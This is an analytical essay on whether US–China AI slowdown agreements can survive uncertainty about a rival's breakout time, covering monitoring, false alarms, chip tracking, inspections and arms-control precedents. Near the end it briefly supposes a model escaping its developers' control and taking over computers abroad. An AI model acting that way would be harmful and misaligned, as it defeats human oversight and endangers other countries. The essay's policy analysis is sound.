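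At the start, when the window is 12 months, 0.032 findings a month (one every 31 months on average) are enough to deter cheating, because cheating is then worth no more than complying. Monitoring at that rate catches only 32 percent of cheats in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and even at the ceiling it would succeed 51 percent of the time. The model therefore shows when a calculating rival would choose to comply, which is a weaker assurance than being able to stop one that cheats.

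Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and concedes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The results are sensitive to these choices. Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the minimum window to 3.45 months, and doubling the cost raises the minimum to 13.8 months, which would rule out the agreement from the start. If the two countries also committed to equal safety research, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and the minimum would be 5.44 months.

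The model also assumes that the windows are known and that every finding is true and public. Gan lists false findings and uncertain capability among the things the model leaves out. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing course alone. If each expects the other to advance, both will, however good the terms are.

### Planning on the short end

Gan's baseline assumes that a country can restart at once, so breakout time equals the response window. A simple extension, which is an illustration and not part of Gan's paper, adds uncertainty by using the invented distribution of breakout times from earlier.

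| Breakout time the government plans on | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for them | Does it beat racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (best estimate) | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 5 months (one-in-twenty case) | 0.077 | 0.43 | No |
| 7.7 months (one-in-twenty case, half the spread) | 0.049 | 1.17 | Yes |

A government that plans on its best estimate of the rival's breakout time signs the agreement. One that plans on the 5th percentile refuses, because it needs monitoring well above the ceiling of 0.056. With the original spread of estimates, a government signs if it plans on the 15th percentile or higher. Halving the spread lowers that threshold to about the 2nd percentile, so a government planning on the 5th would also sign.

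This refusal is easy to reverse. If monitoring cost a little over a quarter less, the government would accept the agreement even when planning for the 5-month case. But if restarting took longer, such as the three months in the running example, the window in the 7.7-month case would be only 4.7 months, and the government would refuse even with the narrower range.

The table uses a mild form of worst-case planning, because the government still trusts monitoring to deter its rival. A stricter government would assume that the rival will cheat. It would then get at most 1.0 if it caught the rival and 0.6 if it didn't, minus the cost of monitoring. It would do better to race however long the window is, so it would refuse any agreement in this game, even if it knew the rival's breakout time exactly.

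A government may refuse an agreement even if it doesn't plan for the worst case. Suppose the rival knows its own breakout time and would cheat whenever it benefited from cheating. At any level of monitoring, a rival with a long breakout time complies and one with a short breakout time cheats, and the government can't tell which it has signed with. If the government weights each case by its probability, the agreement is worth at most about 0.8, compared with 1.0 for racing. If the spread of possible breakout times is halved, the agreement is worth slightly more than 1.0 at the best level of monitoring. With the original spread, a slow rival that didn't want to cheat would lose the agreement because it couldn't show that it was slow.

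### How much suspicion it takes

That calculation assumes that any rival would cheat if it gained by doing so, but a government might trust its rival more than that. Leaving monitoring aside, the agreement is worth 2.5 if the rival is honest and 0.6 if it cheats, so it beats racing unless the rival is more than 79 percent likely to cheat. This threshold is high because, in Gan's payoffs, losing to a rival that cheats is only slightly worse than racing. If losing were worth −5 instead of 0.6, the government would refuse the agreement if it thought cheating was more than 20 percent likely.

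Some people in the American debate are well past either threshold. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China would sign limits on AI knowing that the rule of law would make Americans obey them and that the Communist Party would make sure China didn't. It compares this to Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in nuclear arms control. It also argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down because it is behind. An official who held this view would treat a clean inspection record as a sign of good concealment, so even full compliance would do little to keep the United States in the agreement.

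Mistaken suspicion alone can make an AI agreement unstable. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster for as long as either keeps developing. Each would rather stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, even when neither is that type. At intermediate levels of trust, both stopping at once and both racing to the end are self-enforcing outcomes. High trust makes endless racing very unlikely. Stopping is permanent in this model, which makes stopping first more dangerous than it would be for a state that could restart.

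### The cheat is uncertain too

A state considering cheating may not know its own breakout time either. If it has only the same wide distribution as everyone else, 0.029 findings a month are enough to deter it, slightly fewer than if it knew it needed exactly 12 months. If it also planned for its own worst case, a project that takes 29 months, 0.013 findings a month would be enough. Two very cautious governments could therefore reject an agreement because each fears that the other could break out in 5 months, even though neither would dare to cheat because its own breakout might take 29.

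American arms controllers also required less of monitoring than the argument assumes. They called verification "adequate" if it would reveal violations large enough to matter, in time to respond. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic weapons. The paper separated three questions: what monitors could collect, whether the cheating would be strategically significant, and whether countermeasures would be ready in time. By this standard, whether a covert AI project exists matters less than how fast it could advance undetected.

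That helps with one source of short breakout times. A project may be fast because it has many hidden chips, but many hidden chips are also easier to find. Suppose that doubling the chips halves the breakout time and doubles the rate of findings. The chance of catching the project in time is then the same whatever its size, so planning for a short breakout time requires no extra monitoring. Power use is one reason larger projects are easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and suggests that a state might still generate this much covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much. A project with 1,000 H100s would need about 1.3 megawatts and would be far harder to spot.

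A project may also be fast because it has better methods or a stolen model, and then the adequate standard provides little reassurance. AI research needs relatively few chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges it harder to detect than what past arms control agreements covered. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says this makes inspections for undeclared sites less effective.

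### Treaties that survived doubt

States have stayed in some treaties that they couldn't fully verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The United States publicly raised suspicions in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, but stayed in the treaty.

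The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can live with uncertainty, and even well-founded suspicion, if it doesn't much fear the consequences of being cheated. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A Soviet germ programme was dangerous, but it wasn't going to give Moscow a decisive lead. The convention was stable, but it didn't protect anyone from Soviet cheating, and the parties to an AI agreement would want that protection.

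The SALT agreements of the 1970s, which limited American and Soviet missile launchers, had no on-site inspections, so each side relied on its own satellites and sensors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recounts that treaties from SALT I onwards authorised such monitoring and forbade the parties to interfere with it. Satellites couldn't see inside factories, so negotiators limited launchers, which satellites could count. Washington and Moscow observed SALT II's limits for years although the US Senate never ratified it. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned the limits, citing Soviet violations.

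SALT is a better precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention, because nuclear forces were vital to both sides. It lasted as long as it did partly because cheating would have had to be enormous to matter. A few dozen hidden missiles wouldn't have let either side disarm the other, whereas a few thousand hidden chips might matter a good deal if they ran a strong enough model. For chips, an AI agreement could still use the SALT negotiators' solution of limiting only what each side could count.

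### False alarms

So far we have assumed that every finding is true. Real monitors make mistakes, and the mistaken American finding that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges stood until after the 2003 invasion.

Suppose that 1,000 rivals have signed AI agreements and 50 of them are cheating. Monitoring produces an average of 0.032 findings a month against each cheat, enough to deter a rival with a 12-month window, and false findings against each honest state a tenth as often. Over a year, it exposes about 16 of the 50 cheats and wrongly accuses about 36 of the 950 honest states. Only 31 percent of the accused are guilty, because honest states far outnumber cheats. If 200 of the 1,000 were cheating, 68 percent of the accused would be guilty.

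Planning for the short end of the breakout range makes this worse. If false findings rise in step with true ones, monitoring at 0.077 findings a month catches 30 of the 50 cheats but wrongly accuses 83 honest states, so only 26 percent of the accused are guilty. If two honest states monitor each other for the three years of Gan's pause, the chance of a false finding against at least one of them is 21 percent with the weaker monitoring and 42 percent with the stronger. A government that chose stronger monitoring because it was unsure of its rival would have doubled the chance of a crisis over a false finding.

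A second inspection can filter out most false findings. If it is right nine times out of ten, it confirms about 14 of the 16 true findings and only 4 of the 36 false ones, so four out of five confirmed findings are genuine. But the second inspection takes time, and the rival may be getting closer to breakout while it happens. In Gan's baseline, delaying the response by a month raises the minimum breakout time needed for the agreement to hold from 6.89 months to 7.89, so the agreement that just held at 7.7 months would fail.

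Checking may also be inconclusive. A critical review of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, also titled *AI 2040*, contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, where radar stations can detect a missile launch and each side knows that the other has them. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would instead go to experts who notoriously disagree. The reviewer worries that governments would then trigger the plan's most drastic penalty, destroying each other's data centres, for reasons that had little to do with AI. By the same reasoning, they might fail to trigger it against a real cheat while the experts argued.

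### From doubt to leaving

Even a worried state has to decide whether leaving the agreement would make it safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build human-level AI, gives the usual reason why it might. A state that doesn't know how close its rival is sees less value in waiting and rushes to deploy. Reliable monitoring that showed the rival to be far behind would remove the pressure to rush.

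Whether hidden progress can break an agreement depends on how dangerous both sides think racing is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that hold their models to a pace that safety research can match, while each can hide its latest model for a fixed time. If the shared danger is low, restraint fails however short that time is, because racing is more profitable. If the danger is high enough, restraint holds however long they can hide. In between, it holds only if the hiding time is short, because a longer one lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government would therefore need to know how much both sides feared a race before it could tell whether secrecy threatened its agreement.

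But high danger can also make the threatened response unbelievable. Gan reruns the agreement game with the much higher risks of the takeoff scenario behind the game, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than restart and join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

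Plan A has a similar weakness, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres, but a government might hesitate to do so because it would lose its own in return. The plan also lets computing capacity grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while holding back software. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. One that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A state that feared its rival would start one would be tempted to go first. If those speeds are right, the best estimate is as alarming as the worst case, and knowing more about the rival's breakout time wouldn't make the agreement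 stable.

Treaty terms also slow an exit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allow a party to withdraw if it declares the extraordinary events that forced it to. A state would have trouble justifying withdrawal by the fifth percentile of an intelligence estimate, because an estimate isn't an event. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, which would also give the rival time to prepare. It predicts that the main penalty for breaking the rules would be damage to a state's reputation.

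A state can hedge without giving notice or explaining itself. Uncertainty is therefore more likely to lead states first to keep restart teams and spare chips at permitted sites, and to end the agreement later, after each side has seen the other's preparations and raised its estimate of the other's ability to break out. Gan's game leaves out this path because its players can only pause or race.

### Breakdown compared with covert projects

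Members of the AI Futures Project have given rough odds for the two dangers to Plan A. One estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or weakening significantly within ten years. Another puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20 percent. That member thinks a breakdown would turn out slightly less badly than a covert project, but not by enough to offset the difference in probability, and so regards breakdown as the larger and more neglected risk.

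Both figures are judgements by the people who designed the plan, and neither comes from a record of similar agreements. The 20 percent is hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Presumably, much of the 20 percent allows for the chance that this calculation is wrong.

The comparison modestly supports the idea that an agreement can fail without successful cheating, but it doesn't show that uncertainty would be the cause. The 50 percent covers every kind of breakdown, and a new president who disliked the deal could end it while knowing China's breakout time exactly. Uncertainty could still account for a large share of that risk. A 50 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year. If each side falsely accused the other once every 29 years on average, and every accusation ended the agreement, false accusations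 alone would produce that rate. Nobody knows whether they would be that common, or whether governments would end the agreement over each one.

### When uncertainty is enough

Uncertainty can destroy an agreement that both sides are keeping, but several conditions have to hold together:

- The range has to straddle the minimum. In Gan's baseline, the best estimate must be above 6.89 months and the short end below it. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so that agreement fails even with perfect information.
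- Governments have to act on the short end. They may do so from caution, or because they believe that the rival knows its own breakout time and would exploit a short one.
- Monitoring has to be unable to cover the short end at a price both would pay. This is more likely if the rival's possible speed comes from methods or stolen models than if it comes from hidden chips, which are easier to find.
- Losing to a cheat has to look much worse than racing, while racing doesn't look so dangerous that both sides would hold back anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention survived because the United States didn't expect to lose much.
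- Neither side can clear up an alarm, or prove that it is slower than the other fears, within the time that the response window allows.

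## What narrows the uncertainty, and what it costs

A government worried about a rival's AI breakout would most like to rule out the shortest plausible breakout times. In the running example, the one-in-twenty case is a breakout in 5 months, while detection and response take 8 months. Counting chips narrows the estimate of the rival's hidden chip stock. Inspections and informants don't change the breakout time, but they can reveal a project sooner. Only monitoring research provides information about the rival's methods, but it is the least effective of these measures.

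### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each kind of measure works as projects get smaller. Chip tracking loses the least effectiveness because few companies make the parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those few plants could record every new chip and follow it to a declared site. A thief might still steal a few in transit, but tracking does not stop working below a certain project size. If it works from the first day of an agreement, nobody can add new chips to a hidden stock.

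Inspectors would still have to find the chips sold earlier, perhaps a million of which are hard to trace today. This gets harder as the world's stock grows, because ruling out a hidden million requires accounting for 95 percent of the chips when there are 20 million and 99.5 percent when there are 200 million.

In the example, the rival's hidden stock could be half or twice the estimate. If accounting narrowed that to a factor of 1.4 either way, the one-in-twenty breakout time would rise from 5.0 months to 6.4, and the chance of responding too late would fall from 22 percent to 14. With an exact count, the breakout time would be 7.1 months and the chance of responding too late 10 percent.

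Showing that a declaration is complete takes much longer than checking what it lists. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its nuclear material to the IAEA that autumn but didn't admit to the bombs until March 1993. The declaration didn't at first match inspectors' estimates of how much enriched uranium the country's pilot plant had made, so the inspectors worked through years of the plant's operating records. In September 1993, nearly two years after the declaration, the agency reported no sign that anything was missing. It didn't conclude until 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

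South Africa's government wanted inspectors to succeed, and its nuclear programme was small. Inspectors still took about twice as long to give a first reassuring answer as the 12-month breakout time in the example. An AI agreement would have to protect its parties during inspections, when the range of breakout estimates would be widest.

### Finding what nobody declared

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In the study on which the 10,000 threshold is based, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in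 its sample and missed all four below it. Electricity records help less, since smelters, cryptocurrency mines and university campuses also draw 10 megawatts.

Limits on hidden compute rule out some of the shortest breakout times. In the example, the goal takes 200,000 H100-years with today's methods, so a single site with 10,000 H100s would need 20 years. It could finish before an eight-month response only if its methods were 30 times as efficient. But a state that works hard at concealment might hide 100,000 H100s. Those would need two years with today's methods, so methods three times as efficient would be enough.

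A rival could also divide 200,000 chips among 20 sites of 10,000, but each site would be another chance to make a mistake. If every site had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being discovered would be 88 percent. It would be lower if all the sites used the same trick, since a trick that fooled inspectors at one site would probably fool them at the others.

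*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best tools against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

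The chance that an informant exposes a covert project depends on the size of its staff. Suppose each person who understands the project has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of reporting it credibly. Over the nine-month response window from the first example, a project with 200 such people would have an 83 percent chance of exposure, and one with 20 would have a 16 percent chance. If AI systems do most of the research, a covert project may need only a small staff. Informants cost little, but some of their reports are false, and a government can punish the people it suspects of talking.

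Inspectors could follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state has no right to refuse, yet no member has ever used this power. Demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation, which probably puts governments off. A yearly quota of visits to randomly chosen sites would avoid that, though many trips would be wasted.

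If tips and visits cut detection time from five months to three, the chance of being too late would fall from 22 percent to about 10 percent, though the rival's breakout time would not change.

### Know-how is where the measures are weakest

About half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, according to work cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. No known technique could find every cluster that small. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, so a researcher could develop such methods on equipment that nobody has to declare.

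Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods show their value only at scale. Inspectors could therefore review the code for training runs at large declared sites and look for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a covert project from finishing its work on monitored chips, but it wouldn't reveal secret research. There are also few researchers to watch, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands. Making this work a crime might cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, though that is an informal guess.

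These measures are also the most intrusive. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, resident auditors, and official review of papers before publication. A government could use all of them to silence critics or suppress legitimate research.

How much anyone gains from counting chips depends on how uncertain the rival's methods are. The example assumed that their efficiency could be 1.4 times better or worse than the estimate. Nobody has measured this, and a factor of three seems possible too. With a median of 12 months, the one-in-twenty breakout times are:

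| What the government learns | Methods uncertain by a factor of 1.4 | Methods uncertain by a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5.0 months | 3.1 months |
| Hidden chips to within a factor of 1.4 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Hidden chips exactly | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Efficiency of methods exactly | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If the rival's methods are uncertain by a factor of three, even a perfect count of its hidden chips would add less than three weeks to the worst-case breakout time. Knowing the methods exactly would add more than two months, but no known form of monitoring could provide that knowledge.

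### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Monitoring also gives a rival information it could use in an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is why states seldom limit their weapons, even when doing so would save them all money. A state could address its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections, but the inspections would reveal too much. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

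Any agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must make cheating likely enough to come to light, and it must not give the watching side so great an advantage that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can invest in arms in each period, and a deal that relies only on the other side's own intelligence holds if, leaving out the discount for waiting one period:

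(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that the investment succeeds in that period, τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt, S the total saving from the deal, G the gain from being newly armed, and k the cost of trying. The other side always learns of a success, so the first bracket is the total chance that it discovers cheating. With invented values of 5 percent for λ, 10 for S, 30 for G and 0.2 for k, the deal holds if τ is at least about 8 percent. If the other side's own intelligence raises τ to only 4 percent, the arming state has to allow enough access to make up the difference. If it can safely allow only enough to reach 6 percent, no deal is possible, even though both states would gain from one.

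Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain refused them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The most successful limits of the period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after 1991 because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam. This adds to the motives described earlier, and it means that even a state complying with limits can have good reason to obstruct inspections.

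Data centres are hard to monitor because permitted and forbidden work can run on the same machines. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that an inspector checking the size of a training run could learn where a state's computing bottlenecks are, which sites do military work, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. A rival could use this information to choose targets or copy the laboratory's methods. A state must also consider what better AI might later infer from records it hands over today. So it restricts the data, which increases doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to ask for more access. Better monitoring technology can make this worse, because the tools that detect cheating also extract secrets.

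### How much openness leaks

Plan A would open far more than data centres. One member of the AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI capabilities progress would reach covert projects under three degrees of openness. With total research transparency, almost all code and methods are public. Under filtered access, researchers work at guarded sites, and auditors send out agreed reports. Under tight secrecy, researchers and auditors stay inside the sites, with almost no outside contact.

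| Access to research | Methods and data that leak | Model weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Safety information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all public | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Tight secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from computing power, and that a covert project can get the second half only by stealing weights. The first row is therefore half of 67 percent plus half of 10 percent. For each year of progress in the open, a covert project would gain about four and a half months' worth without doing the work itself under total transparency, three under filtered access, and less than one under tight secrecy.

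These are one author's estimates. The figures for methods and data come from a separate paper by the group, which calls the figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. The even split between methods and computing is an assumption. The group still prefers total transparency, because it fears badly designed regulation more than covert projects and wants outsiders to be able to check the rules. That ranking is reasonable for people who think most of the danger comes from AI itself, but a government that mainly fears its rival would worry more about covert projects.

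Openness can also lengthen the worst-case breakout time while raising the risk of responding too late. Suppose the rival's methods are uncertain by a factor of three, and publishing everything removes this uncertainty because a covert project uses only public methods. With a median of 12 months, the one-in-twenty breakout time rises from 3.1 months to 5.4. If the published methods also make the covert project 1.75 times as efficient, the median falls to under seven months and the one-in-twenty time drops back to 3.1. A worst-case planner would see no change, but the chance of responding too late would double from 31 percent to 62 percent.

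Engineers are trying to find ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. Two linked proposals, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describe one way to do this. Devices on a data centre's network cables record its traffic. The owner keeps the records, and the verifier receives only a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The verifier picks some records at random for a sealed computer to check, and the computer gives its answer in a format both sides have agreed on.

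Sampling reduces the number of records that need checking. If 1 percent of the records show forbidden work, checking a random 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But the system covers only declared chips, and Daley cautions that no one has shown that such designs can withstand a hostile state. Each answer may also leak a little information.

### Three inspections or seven

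Even with much better tools, somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits, and Washington wanted seven, down from about 20 in 1960. Better seismology explains some of that drop, but Daley notes that the three and the seven were political judgments and did not come from technical experts.

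The science couldn't settle how many visits were enough, because that depended on how likely detection had to be. In a hypothetical year with 50 ambiguous tremors, five of them secret tests, three visits chosen at random would have a 28 percent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 55 percent chance. A government that wanted near certainty should have rejected both numbers, while one that thought a 28 percent risk of exposure would deter Moscow could have accepted three.

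The talks failed to produce a full ban, partly because of the dispute over inspections. The treaty signed that August left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground for more than a quarter of a century, so the refusal to accept some doubt had a downside too.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also point out that an explosion can be muffled by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents assumed it was easy and supporters assumed it was hard. Daley expects the same argument over AI, where an opponent can always describe another way to hide a training run. Coe and Vaynman think domestic hawks prevail mainly because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy the hawks. But the test-ban record suggests some hawks would have asked for more no matter what inspectors were allowed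 to see.

Political uncertainty can also favour agreements. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book argues that leadership changes and domestic unrest can make arms control possible.

### Living with the doubt

States can tolerate more uncertainty about a rival if breakout would take longer. A government that accepts a 5 percent chance of an attempted breakout beating its eight-month response needs a median breakout time of 19 months if the rival's methods are uncertain by a factor of 1.4, and 31 months if they are uncertain by a factor of three. The September 2026 proposal's target of two to three years covers the first case and, at its upper end, the second. An exact count of hidden chips would reduce the required median by about five months in either case, which gives governments some idea of what intrusive accounting is worth.

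Margins don't expose any state's secrets, but they require lower limits on AI for everyone, every year, whether or not anybody cheats, which delays whatever benefits stronger models would bring. The leading state also gives up more than the others, which will make it the hardest to persuade.

Agreed procedures for explaining anomalies cost much less. The critical review *AI 2040* argues that Plan A gives governments no way to settle a disagreement short of destroying computing capacity. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, and governments dispute whether to allow the work. The SALT negotiators addressed such problems in 1972 by creating a standing commission where each side could raise questions about the other's compliance. For AI, Daley recommends a rapid challenge process with penalties that escalate, for example from closer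 inspection to suspended market access.

Such a procedure takes time, and a cheating state could stall on purpose. A fixed deadline would limit the delay, with the penalties beginning if the accused state had not let inspectors see the site by then.

The United States and China have taken a small step in this direction. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after their presidents met in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Economic officials had already discussed early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI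 incident reporting channel*. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still in development. The channel is for serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments also plan to exchange methods of testing those models.

The channel could help when an accident looks like a breakout, for example if a model escaped its developers' control and took over computers abroad. It can't verify anything, and it doesn't limit AI. It costs almost nothing to run, but a state that reports an accident reveals a weakness, and a state that is cheating could use the channel to send false reassurance. A false report would leave a record, though, and if inspectors later disproved it, the rival would have much better evidence of bad faith than an unexplained anomaly.

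A state can hedge without shortening its own breakout time, for example by guarding its models' weights. Good security makes it less likely that the rival starts from a stolen system, and it threatens nobody. But it also slows a laboratory's researchers and makes it harder for outsiders to check that the laboratory's models are safe.

Plan A includes an unusual hedge in which the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither state could realistically defend its centres if the agreement collapsed, so each would destroy its own and fall back on a small agreed reserve of chips. This would lengthen both states' breakout times. It would also put enormous investments within a rival's reach, and it depends on two host countries that may not want the data centres.

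Governments can also authorise penalties in advance, so that trade restrictions begin as soon as a finding is confirmed. If that cut response time from three months to one, the chance of being too late would fall to about 10 percent, the same as with faster detection. The state also wouldn't need to keep a team of researchers ready to restart. But trade restrictions might not stop a project that already has its chips. Iklé's doubt that governments would keep up sanctions for long applies here too.
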